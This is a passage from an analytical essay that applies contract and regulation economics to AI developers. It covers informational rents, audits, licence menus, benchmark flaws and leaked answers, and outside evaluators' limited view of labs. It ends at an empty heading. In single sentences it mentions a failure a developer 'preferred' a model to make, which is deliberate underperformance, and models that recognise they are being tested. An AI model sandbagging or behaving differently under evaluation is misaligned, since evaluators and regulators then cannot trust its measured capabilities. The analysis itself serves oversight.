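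OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. It limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, and a lab deciding how much to disclose could not know the consequences.

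It is less clear that Anthropic received its order because of its models' abilities. The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same flaws. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, some people blamed the company's sharing of a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications firm, and others blamed its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. If the dispute was the real cause, we can learn little from the episode about what developers lose by revealing ability.

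The mechanism also differs from the one in the economic models, where the principal toughens its terms because it has learned that the developer can meet them cheaply. In June the government's stated concern was national security, and it may not have known what better safeguards would cost. But a lab that expects a capable AI model to attract tighter controls has a similar reason to understate what the model can do.

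There is no evidence that any lab concealed anything in this episode. Anthropic had publicised Mythos's abilities, and OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before releasing it. In the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, who organised an open letter against the order, said that Anthropic had partly brought the situation on itself by playing up Mythos. A lab that agreed with him might say less next time, but nobody has yet tested that prediction.

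The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for Congress to pass rules that would bind this administration and future ones. Clear rules would give labs more certainty about the consequences of disclosure. But a regulator should not promise to ignore what it learns, as the benefits agency does. The agency's promise wastes a little money, but a regulator that ignored evidence of a dangerous model could allow serious harm.

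### Why labs advertise anyway

Most labs spend far more effort proving their ability than hiding it. Fable 5 launched with the highest score then recorded on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Laffont and Tirole point out that the economist Bengt Holmström had already modelled this behaviour. In his model, agents work hard to look able because a competitive market pays them according to their past performance.

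Developers have less reason to hide their ability when more than one buyer can hire them. Roland and Sekkat's *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market* links the ratchet effect to the state being the only employer of managers. Once a large private sector can hire them too, managers have reason to build a reputation, and the state can no longer easily impose tougher terms on those who do well. Similarly, if an abler developer that had proved itself could earn 12 elsewhere in the second year, the agency would have to match that. The developer would then gain nothing by hiding its ability, and the usual first-year menu would work.

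But other customers can learn little from a high test score about what the claims software costs to build. The agency may be the only buyer that learns that cost, and the developer gains little from a reputation for low costs if customers use it to bargain down the price.

The ratchet effect is probably stronger in regulation. A lab can take its reputation to another customer, but it cannot get away from the Commerce Department without leaving the country. Customers also rarely pay a lab more because it can add safeguards cheaply, so a reputation for this ability earns the lab little to offset a stricter rule. Labs have more mixed incentives to hide dangerous abilities, since an ability that worries a regulator can also attract customers. Mythos's skill at finding security flaws was valuable to companies that wanted to fix their own software, but it also alarmed the government.

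## What tests and audits do to the rent

So far the benefits agency has learned about its developer only from the developer's choices. It could also have an engineer check the developer's timesheets, for example. Such evidence shrinks the informational rent because it makes posing as a less able developer risky. How far the rent shrinks depends on how often the evidence is wrong and how much the agency can make a developer lose.

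### Audits that never accuse an honest developer

The simplest case is an audit that costs money but is always accurate. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, studied a regulator that can pay to see a firm's actual costs. The regulator's best policy is to audit only firms that reported high costs, and to order a refund to consumers if actual costs are lower than the report implied.

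Let K be the chance of an audit multiplied by the fine, which is what an abler developer expects to pay in fines if it takes the small contract. A less able developer in the small contract is honest, so it never pays a fine. If the small contract covers q kinds of form, an abler developer gains 2q by posing as less able and loses K on average. The agency therefore has to leave it a rent of only 2q − K, or nothing if K is larger than 2q.

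| Average fine for posing (K) | Less able developer's kinds of form | Abler developer's rent | Agency's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 22 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 24.75 |
| 12 or more | 6 | 0 | 25 |

While K is below 8, the small contract stays at four kinds of form, because a fifth would add 2 to the rent, just as it would without audits. Once K passes 8, there is no rent left to save, and the agency enlarges the small contract to K/2 kinds, the most it can include without tempting a developer to misrepresent itself. At K = 12, the contract reaches the efficient six. Weak verification therefore saves the agency money before it restores any of the missing work, so an outsider who judged the audits by contract size would think they had no effect. Baron and Besanko found the same separation in an important case of their model, where the regulator's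 initial price does not depend on its auditing.

The result changes if the fine grows with the contract. Laffont and Martimort compare a fixed fine with one that takes back whatever the developer gained by lying. Suppose the agency audits half of all small contracts. With a fixed fine of 8, K is 4, so the small contract covers four kinds of form and the rent is 4. If the agency confiscates the gain instead, each extra kind of form adds 1 to the rent instead of 2, because the agency takes back the gain half the time. The small contract grows to five kinds, the rent is 5, and the agency's payoff is 22.25 instead of 22.

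### Paying for audits that find nothing

Suppose an audit costs 1, or $100,000, and a developer caught posing as the other type has to repay the whole price. An impostor spends 12 on a small contract of six kinds for 24, so it gains 12 if it escapes and loses 12 if it is caught. Auditing half of the small contracts is enough to remove the temptation. The agency can then order the efficient amounts from both types without paying rent, and its payoff after audit costs is 24.75. With a larger fine it could audit less often and save more, so in theory the largest available fine is best when audits make no mistakes.

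If the audits deter every impostor, however, the agency knows that any developer choosing the small contract is honest, and it has no reason to spend $100,000 confirming it. But a developer that expects the agency to skip the audit will pose after all. Laffont and Martimort note that without a commitment to audit, both sides end up acting unpredictably. In the example, one abler developer in 23 would pose, just enough to make auditing worth its cost, and the agency would still audit half of the small contracts. The agency's payoff would fall only slightly, to about 24.7, because the refund is much larger than the cost of an audit. But if refunds went to the Treasury, the agency would gain nothing from catching impostors and would stop auditing.

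Regulators that cannot pay or fine firms have a harder version of this problem. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh 2026) models a regulator that sets a pollution limit for a firm without knowing how cleanly the firm can operate. The firm can refuse the limit and shut down, and the regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the truth. If the regulator can commit to its whole policy in advance, it gives the cleanest firms one common limit without inspecting them. It sometimes inspects firms in the middle, rewarding those that told the truth with a looser limit, and it excludes the dirtiest firms.

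Ahmadzadeh then compares a regulator that can commit only to limits with one that can commit only to inspections. The first can still make itself inspect by announcing that any firm claiming to be dirty will face an impossibly strict limit unless it has been inspected. The firm would refuse that limit and the regulator would get nothing, so the regulator prefers to inspect. The second regulator never does better than the first and may do worse, because it has to inspect some dirty firms that it would rather have excluded. In this model, a legislature that wanted credible audits would do more good by setting the consequences of an uninspected claim than by setting an inspection schedule.

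### Tests that make mistakes

Most evidence about a developer's costs is less reliable than a perfect audit. For example, the agency might look at the computing bills for a similar job and treat low bills as a sign that the developer is more able than it claims. Suppose a developer that really is less able fails this test with probability 0.1, and a more able one posing as less able fails with probability 0.4.

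The agency offers the efficient six kinds for 24 and adds a bonus of 4 for passing and a penalty of 36 for failing. For the honest developer, the bonus is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on average and the penalty costs 0.1 × 36 = 3.6, so the two cancel out. An abler developer posing as the less able one gains 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and loses 0.4 × 36 = 14.4, a net loss of 12. This cancels the 12 it would otherwise have gained by posing, so it has no rent and both types do the efficient amount of work. The agency gets 25, as if it knew the developer's costs, even though six in ten impostors would pass its test.

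Riordan and Sappington established when this is possible in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (1988). For example, it is enough for the test to have at least as many possible results as there are types of developer, and for the probabilities of those results to differ suitably between types. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean had found much the same for auctions. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel point out in *Optimal state-contingent regulation under limited liability* (2006) that the other bidders' reports serve as the test in that setting.

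The weaker the test, the larger the penalty needed to remove the rent. *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design under limited liability* (Danau and Vinella 2016) restates the formulas for the bonus and penalty. The penalty is the rent multiplied by the honest developer's chance of passing, divided by the difference between the two failure rates. With failure rates of 0.1 for the honest developer and 0.4 for the impostor, it is 12 × 0.9/0.3 = 36. If the impostor's failure rate were 0.11 instead, the test would be almost worthless as evidence, yet a penalty of 1,080 would still remove the whole rent. That is $108 million on a contract worth $2.4 million, and one honest developer in ten would have to pay it.

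### When the developer cannot bear the penalty

Even the penalty of 36 is one and a half times the contract's price. A start-up might go bankrupt if it had to pay that much, and a court might refuse to enforce the penalty. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel therefore assume a limit on what a firm can lose, whatever the evidence turns out to be. They find that if the limit is high enough or the evidence is informative enough, the regulator can still do as well as if it knew the firm's costs. Otherwise the usual distortion and rent return.

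In the example, if failing the test costs the developer L, the most it can lose, a bonus of L/9 for passing lets an honest developer break even. An impostor then loses L/3 on average, so the test is equivalent to a perfect audit with an average fine of L/3. When L is 12, the rent is 4 and the less able developer still does four kinds of form. The rent disappears when L is 24, but the less able developer does the efficient six kinds only when L reaches 36. If the agency can do no more than withhold the whole payment, L rises with the size of the contract, and the best small contract is about 5.3 kinds with a rent of about 3.6.

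A test can help even if the developer cannot lose anything, as long as the agency sees the result before deciding how much work to order. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel's rule then raises or lowers the virtual cost according to how much more likely an impostor is than an honest developer to produce that result. The agency orders about 4.7 kinds of form from developers that pass and none from those that fail. Its payoff rises from 20 to about 20.9, but one honest developer in ten loses its contract.

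With several cost types, the agency also has to stop developers from imitating those in the middle. A low-cost developer might claim middling costs for the higher basic payment, and a high-cost one might do so because the bonuses and penalties suit it. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel recommend a reward for one test result and the same punishment for all the others, since this keeps the largest loss as small as possible. Danau and Vinella show that this scheme can deter one of these groups from imitating the middle types while encouraging the other. Adding an intermediate payment for one of the results makes it more likely that no developer wants to imitate another. In some cases where even that fails, the agency has to distort the amount of work although it pays no rent.

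### Evidence the buyer cannot prove

A demonstration may give an official a strong impression of how able the developer is but no evidence that would stand up in court. The agency cannot base a bonus or a penalty on that impression, but it can use it to change what it offers. Suppose the impression is right three times in four. If the developer seems more able, the chance that it is more able is three-quarters, and the agency's best menu has only the large contract, eight kinds for 16. If the developer seems less able, the chance is one-quarter, and the small contract grows to about 5.3 kinds.

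The agency's average payoff rises from 20 to about 21.3, and the abler developer's average rent falls from 8 to about 2.7. A quarter of less able developers also lose out, because they seem abler than they are and the agency then offers them nothing they can afford to accept. Both types therefore do better if the official is unimpressed, which gives a developer a reason to hold back in a demonstration unless it needs to impress the agency to win the work.

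An agency could also choose which evidence to buy, such as a technical interview, a trial project or an outside assessment. Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, found cases where a computer can work out the best choice efficiently, but in general even getting close to it is computationally intractable. Buyers with many possible tests will have to rely on rules of thumb.

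### Licences that only compliant models can profit from

The tests described so far guard against able developers that understate their ability. A regulator that approves AI models worries instead that a provider whose model breaks the rules will apply anyway and be approved by luck. Making a failed application more expensive deters such providers, and the simplest way to do this is to charge an application fee.

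Suppose approval is worth 100 to a provider and the fee is 15, the ratio that *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* uses in a simulation. If the test wrongly approves 20% of non-compliant models, applying with such a model is worth 20 on average, more than the fee, so every provider that has one applies and a fifth of them are approved. If the test wrongly approves only 5%, none of them apply. But if the test is so strict that compliant models pass less than 15% of the time, providers with compliant models stay away too. For frontier models, deterring non-compliant applicants would take a very accurate test. If approval were worth $10 billion and applying cost $10 million, the test could wrongly approve no more than one non-compliant model in a thousand.

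The paper replaces the pass-or-fail test with a menu of licences. Each licence states how much the provider may earn for each possible test result, up to a cap. The regulator aims for a menu in which a provider whose model breaks the rules would not recover the fee, on average, under any licence, while every compliant provider would recover it under at least one. If it succeeds, non-compliant providers stay out and compliant ones come in, without the regulator having to know which is which.

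Each model has an evidence distribution, which gives the probability of each possible test result. The paper's main theorem is that a menu can keep out every non-compliant provider and keep in every compliant one if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed convex set. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that any random mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant.

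Many sensible rules violate the second condition. Suppose a regulator requires claims software to read at least 65% of forms correctly in English and at least 65% in Spanish. One model scores 90% in English and 50% in Spanish, and another scores 50% and 90%. Both fail, but a provider that tosses a coin for each form to choose between them scores 70% in both languages and passes without improving either model.

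No menu of licences can admit this provider, which meets the rule, while shutting out both of the failing models it mixes. Under any given licence, the provider's average earnings are halfway between what the two models would earn, so if neither model can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. The regulator has to decide whether the mixture is a trick, since its users really would get 70% accuracy in each language.

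The same difficulty affects checklists, where a provider fails if it misses any requirement. Each requirement may be enforceable by itself even when the combination is not. A regulator can respond by treating every mixture of failing models as failing, which keeps out bad providers but also excludes some good ones. It can instead change the rule to a minimum for average accuracy across the two languages. This rule meets the condition because a mixture's average accuracy is an average of its models' average accuracies, but it would also accept a model that did very badly in one language and very well in the other.

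Three experiments test these ideas. In the first, a regulator bans three specific patterns of results, and a provider mixes them equally. If the regulator compares the mixture with each banned pattern separately, the provider gets a valuable licence. If the regulator also bans mixtures, the provider has no reason to apply. In the second, image classifiers had to tell land birds from water birds in a dataset where the background usually indicates the answer. After 300 images for calibration, the licence of a model trained to rely less on backgrounds grew to the earnings cap of 250, while that of an ordinary model never earned back the fee of 15. Nearly all the difference came from hard images, such as water birds on land.

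The third experiment simulated a fairness rule that required the rates of favourable predictions for two groups to differ by less than 0.6. The regulator lists no banned patterns. The provider in effect bets on its own model, and its licence gains value with each result that suggests the gap is small enough. A provider with an unfair model cannot expect to profit from any such bet. But the regulator's measure tends to overstate the gap, so some compliant providers with a gap of 0.5 stayed out, while those with a gap of 0.45 took part.

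These guarantees assume that providers know how their own models behave, that they care about average profit, and that a model behaves in the test as it does in use. The experiments used small classifiers and simulated data, and a general-purpose AI model may be much harder to test.

### Letting developers choose how strictly to be tested

A developer may not know whether its product works, but it usually has a better idea than the regulator. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, treat the developer's private estimate as its type. Their regulator wants to be lenient with proposals that probably work and strict with the rest, so it offers a menu of tests that leads developers to sort themselves. Each option combines a fee, a reward if the proposal passes, and an approval threshold, which is the chance that a proposal that does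 not work will pass.

In one numerical example, the regulator wants no more than a quarter of approved proposals to be useless. The least confident developers it will consider think there is an 80% chance that their proposal doesn't work. The threshold for them has to be 0.4%, so strict that only about 5% of working proposals would pass. The reward is 100 and the fee is 1.3, which leaves these developers with no profit on average.

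For a more confident developer, who thinks its proposal has an even chance of working, the regulator could safely set a threshold of about 17.6%, at which 53% of working proposals pass. If it offered this looser test with the same reward and fee as the strict one, every developer would choose it. The regulator can instead offer the looser test with a reward of 13 and a fee of 3.2. The confident developer then slightly prefers the looser test, while the less confident one slightly prefers the strict test because under the looser one it would pay the higher fee and usually fail.

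Shi and colleagues use two measures of the cost of this sorting. The first is the informational rent, which in the example is the roughly 1.4 that the confident developer earns. The second is the screening cost, which is what the menu costs the regulator beyond offering everyone the strict test. The screening cost is close to zero in the example because the confident developer would have earned nearly the same 1.4 under the strict test, and they prove that the regulator can make it as small as it likes. The classic menu of contracts has to give up some useful work to sort developers, but here sorting also gets more good proposals approved.

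The sorting costs more when the market sets the reward, as it does for drugs and would for most AI products. If approval is worth 100 under either test, the regulator can only vary the fee. It has to charge at least 24.6 for the looser test to stop the less confident developer from choosing it, and the confident one still earns a rent of about 10.5. The regulator doesn't pay this rent, and it collects the larger fee. It also can't sort everyone. With one fairly weak test in the paper, the menu works only for developers who think the chance of failure is above a third.

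With a fixed reward, a more powerful test increases the rent because it recognises good products more reliably, so the developers who expected to pass are more likely to be approved. A failed applicant loses only its fee, whereas in the claims example better evidence lowered the rent by catching more impostors, who then had to pay. The regulator also has to know how powerful its test is before it can set the fees.

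## How far developers' capability claims can be checked

If the benefits agency can't count the kinds of form the software handles, a less able developer can keep 8 by delivering four kinds and claiming eight. An abler developer can keep 16 by doing the same, compared with 8 if it delivers all eight kinds.

Suppose the agency can tell when software handles fewer than four kinds of form but can't tell four from eight. No developer will then build software that handles more than four, whatever contract it has signed. The agency does best to offer every developer 16 for four kinds, and its expected payoff falls from 20 to 16. The abler developer still earns its rent of 8, so the agency bears the whole loss. It no longer gets the four extra kinds that an abler developer could have added for less than they were worth.

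Hidden quality can also destroy a market, as Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed with used cars. Suppose that better software costs more to make, that vendors' costs are spread evenly between nothing and $2 million, and that each product is worth one and a half times its cost to an agency. An agency that can't judge quality has to offer every vendor the same price. If it offers $1 million, only vendors with costs below that accept. Their costs average $500,000, so their software is worth $750,000 on average. If it offers $2 million, every vendor accepts, but the average product is worth only $1.5 million. The agency would lose money on average at any price, so it buys nothing, even though it could have made a good bargain with every vendor if it had known the quality of their software.

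In this market the vendors who do the most careful work have the highest costs, so they leave first. In the claims example, where the agency can check delivery, a high cost only means that the developer finds the same work harder. Akerlof pointed out that the harm dishonest sellers do exceeds the money they take from buyers, because they also drive honest sellers out of business. He listed several institutions that keep such markets going, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. All of them depend on somebody eventually being able to discover what the buyer got.

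### What vendors disclose

An agency can start by asking the vendor. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 American public bodies, does this with a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* scored the 39 completed FactSheets from one to three for how much they revealed. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top mark, but 22 got the lowest mark on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its dataset "with proprietary methods".

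Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned some measure of performance. Vendors that gave a number rarely described the test behind it. For example, one claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". No vendor had used a public dataset, so an official could not repeat a test or compare two vendors on the same one. Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as cutting report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent.

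The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Vendors worried that a competitor could obtain their answers through a public records request, and one described its methods as its "edge". Others could not answer because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it had learned from. Some officials wanted much more technical detail, especially about training data, while one cared only whether the product solved the problem.

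In theory, buyers should treat a vendor's silence as a bad sign. If buyers could easily verify test results, the best vendor would publish its results, the next best would publish to avoid being taken for a worse one, and so on until only the worst had a reason to withhold them. This reasoning fails if publishing helps competitors or if buyers don't penalize vendors for blank answers, and both seem to be true here. The coalition mainly checks that FactSheets are complete, and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate.

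The study measured how much vendors disclosed, not how many of their claims were false. Vendors knew the coalition might publish their answers, so they might tell an agency more in confidence. The researchers recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation and relying on audits, pilots or tests for the evaluation.

Buyers may still be unable to check a developer's claims after they have bought the product. Colleges buy software that predicts which students are likely to drop out, and *Fairness Theatre* describes contracts that generally bar the college from examining or changing the model. Advisers see a list of students the software has flagged. They can find out that a flagged student is doing well, but they may not notice a struggling student the software missed until that student fails to register for the next term. The benefits agency would have a similar problem, because claimants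 whose forms the software wrongly rejects will complain, but few people will report that it wrongly approved theirs.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, which lets buyers compare models without relying on each vendor's description. One of the best known for programming is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from twelve open-source software projects. The model reads a report of a fault and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes tests the model has not seen.

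OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only a function with a particular name, which the bug report did not mention. Others checked for fixes that the report had not asked for.

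OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix or precise details of the bug report for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did both when given only a problem's ID.

Bad tests lower scores by rejecting good work, while leaked answers raise them by rewarding memory. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A model that relied on the fault reports alone should therefore struggle to score much above 84%. Yet on 1 September 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent testing company, showed three models above 96%, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97%. A good programmer can sometimes guess what a badly written test requires, but the models probably earned some of those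 points from memory. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

Scores also depend on who runs the test. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", the research group Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 problems because the others do not run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These omissions make little difference. But in February 2026, Epoch improved the software through which models run commands and edit files and gave them more room to work, and the same models scored significantly higher.

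A lab tends to test its own model under the best possible conditions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it scored about 10% in Epoch's test. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. The released version also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Both scores may have been accurate, but a customer who relied on the first would have expected a stronger model than the one on sale.

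Labs can also choose which results the public sees. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. A company that did this would get a higher published score by luck alone. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest would be about two standard deviations above the average.

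### Checking a delivery and finding a limit

The agency can avoid many of these problems by setting its own test. It could take 400 claim forms that the developer has never seen, fifty of each of the eight kinds, and compare the software's readings with a clerk's. Software built to read only four kinds would fail on half of the forms. If the software read 95% of the 400 forms correctly, the agency could be fairly confident that its true accuracy was within about two percentage points of that figure, provided later forms resembled the sample.

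The test has to cover everything the agency cares about. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four people who maintain projects in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The reviewers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. They objected to untidy code, damage to other parts of the program, and failures to fix the original fault.

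The models in METR's study dated from 2024 and 2025, and unlike human programmers, they had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments. Current models would probably do better. But an agency that paid for every change that passed the tests would have paid for a lot of work it didn't want.

Even a good test of delivery doesn't show how much more the developer could have done. A model that solves a problem has shown that it can, but a failure may be due to poor instructions, too little time or a developer that preferred the model to fail. Tests therefore expose overstated capabilities more reliably than understated ones. They protect the agency against the sellers Akerlof described, who pass off bad goods as good, but the agency pays informational rents to developers that understate how easily they can do the job.

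A model's limits are hard to measure even when nobody is hiding them. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to show where such a model begins to fail, and METR has since added longer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers.

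Capability measurements are rougher for work that has no checkable answer, which includes much valuable work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluators have to judge such work by hand, which is slow, and two experts may disagree.

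OpenAI's records of its own research suggest a shorter horizon on everyday work. In October 2026, its agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. That was double the share in March, but it implies a horizon of only about three hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from similar data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces.

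The two figures are not directly comparable. METR sets self-contained tasks, while real assignments often depend on unwritten knowledge, and OpenAI counted only work that its agents finished without help. OpenAI also reported its own figures, and outsiders cannot examine the underlying records. A customer who wants to know how much of its staff's work a model will do has to rely on either a careful measurement of artificial tasks or a developer's own account of real ones.

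The developer's costs are even harder to discover. Testing the claims software would show what it does, but not whether it took the developer three weeks or a year to build. Published spending figures are of limited help. OpenAI estimated that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, but it valued that use at list prices, so its own cost could be much lower.

### What outside evaluators can see

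Outsiders who work inside a lab can learn things that customers cannot. METR studied Anthropic for about eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

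The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators had kept the right to disclose this removal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could also help other labs speed up.

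Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the companies it works with have given it free access to their models. An evaluator that offended a lab could lose the access it needs for its work. METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

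The next risk report shows what access to the private version can add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that estimate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two.

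In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version would have had much less reason to raise that possibility.

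Evaluators with access still have to trust people inside the lab. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR has reason to be wary of such estimates, because it found in an earlier study that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source programmers, who had believed the tools were speeding them up. Evaluators also need the lab to tell them how it trained and set up the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI completed before the release of GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made the evaluators more confident that their results were not misleading. Models also increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

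Labs gave all of this access voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies could go rogue. A company with more to hide could have declined, so a voluntary scheme is better at confirming the claims of companies willing to be examined than at finding companies that aren't.

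Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act and demand technical access, including to source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission may find it harder to evaluate a model that a lab uses only in-house. The Commission will also need experts who can interpret what it obtains.

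The United States has relied on cooperation, at least formally. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The framework was still unpublished in October, so customers could not know what officials had tested or whether a model had done badly. Even if published, it would not cover models that a lab never intends to release.

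### Penalties for false claims

A developer has less reason to make a false claim if someone is likely to disprove it and punish the company. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent testing, the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. The Commission alleged that Workado had trained the tool to work on academic writing but told customers it had used a much wider range of material.

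A few months earlier, the Commission had settled a case against IntelliVision, a seller of facial recognition software. The company had claimed to train its software on millions of faces. According to the Commission, the images came from about 100,000 people, and the company had generated variations of those images.

Both companies had made fairly precise claims, which the Commission could compare with test results or company records. A claim that a lab's next model will transform medicine is much harder to disprove. So is a claim that a safeguard would be too expensive, because the evidence is in the lab's accounts and its engineers' judgement.

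The penalties in these cases were also light. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims it could not support, keep the evidence for its claims, and write to customers about the settlement, but it paid no fine. If the only consequence is an order to stop, a company can exaggerate until someone objects and keep most of what it earned. Bad publicity may hurt it more, especially if it sells to public bodies that have to justify their choices.

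### What customers and rivals find out

The threat of losing customers can deter developers from selling bad products. Akerlof made this point about brand names, which let buyers retaliate by shopping elsewhere. In the claims example, an abler developer that delivers four kinds of form instead of eight gains an extra 8. If the agency discovers this and never hires the developer again, the developer loses its usual rent of 8 on every later contract, so honesty is more profitable if it expects to win more than one of them.

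A less able developer is harder to discipline because its contract only covers its costs, so it loses nothing if the agency refuses to hire it again. An abler developer earns an informational rent, which the agency tries to reduce but which also gives the developer a reason to protect its reputation. If the agency uses what it learns in the first year to cut the rent in the second, it weakens that reason. An agency that can't check delivery may therefore do better to pay somewhat more than costs and make clear that the extra depends on good work.

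Rival labs also have strong reasons to check one another's claims. When OpenAI looked for leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified, it tested models from Anthropic and Google as well as its own. But its evidence should be treated with caution too, because OpenAI competes with those companies and chose which benchmark to examine and which to recommend in its place. It published examples of the leaked answers, which let other researchers judge part of its case.

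People can learn a great deal about widely sold models by using them. Epoch could check o3's score because OpenAI had put the model on sale, and programmers who pay for a coding tool soon notice whether it works. Smaller vendors that sell to governments face less scrutiny because their products may have only a few customers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* recommends that public bodies share their experience of vendors, which can partly make up for this. One vendor in that study said openness had brought it more opportunities with state and local governments.

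None of this reveals what an unreleased model can do, because only the lab's own staff use it. Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed that a panel of experts should verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, which neither public benchmarks nor ordinary customers could settle.

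## Contracts that tie terms to a developer's capability

The expert panel came late in a long effort by Microsoft and OpenAI to tie their contract to what OpenAI could build. From 2019, Microsoft was to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most human work. The companies changed this term several times, and in April 2026 they stopped tying payments to AGI. Each version of the contract dealt differently with the fact that OpenAI knew more than Microsoft about how close it was to AGI.

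### A clause that OpenAI could trigger alone

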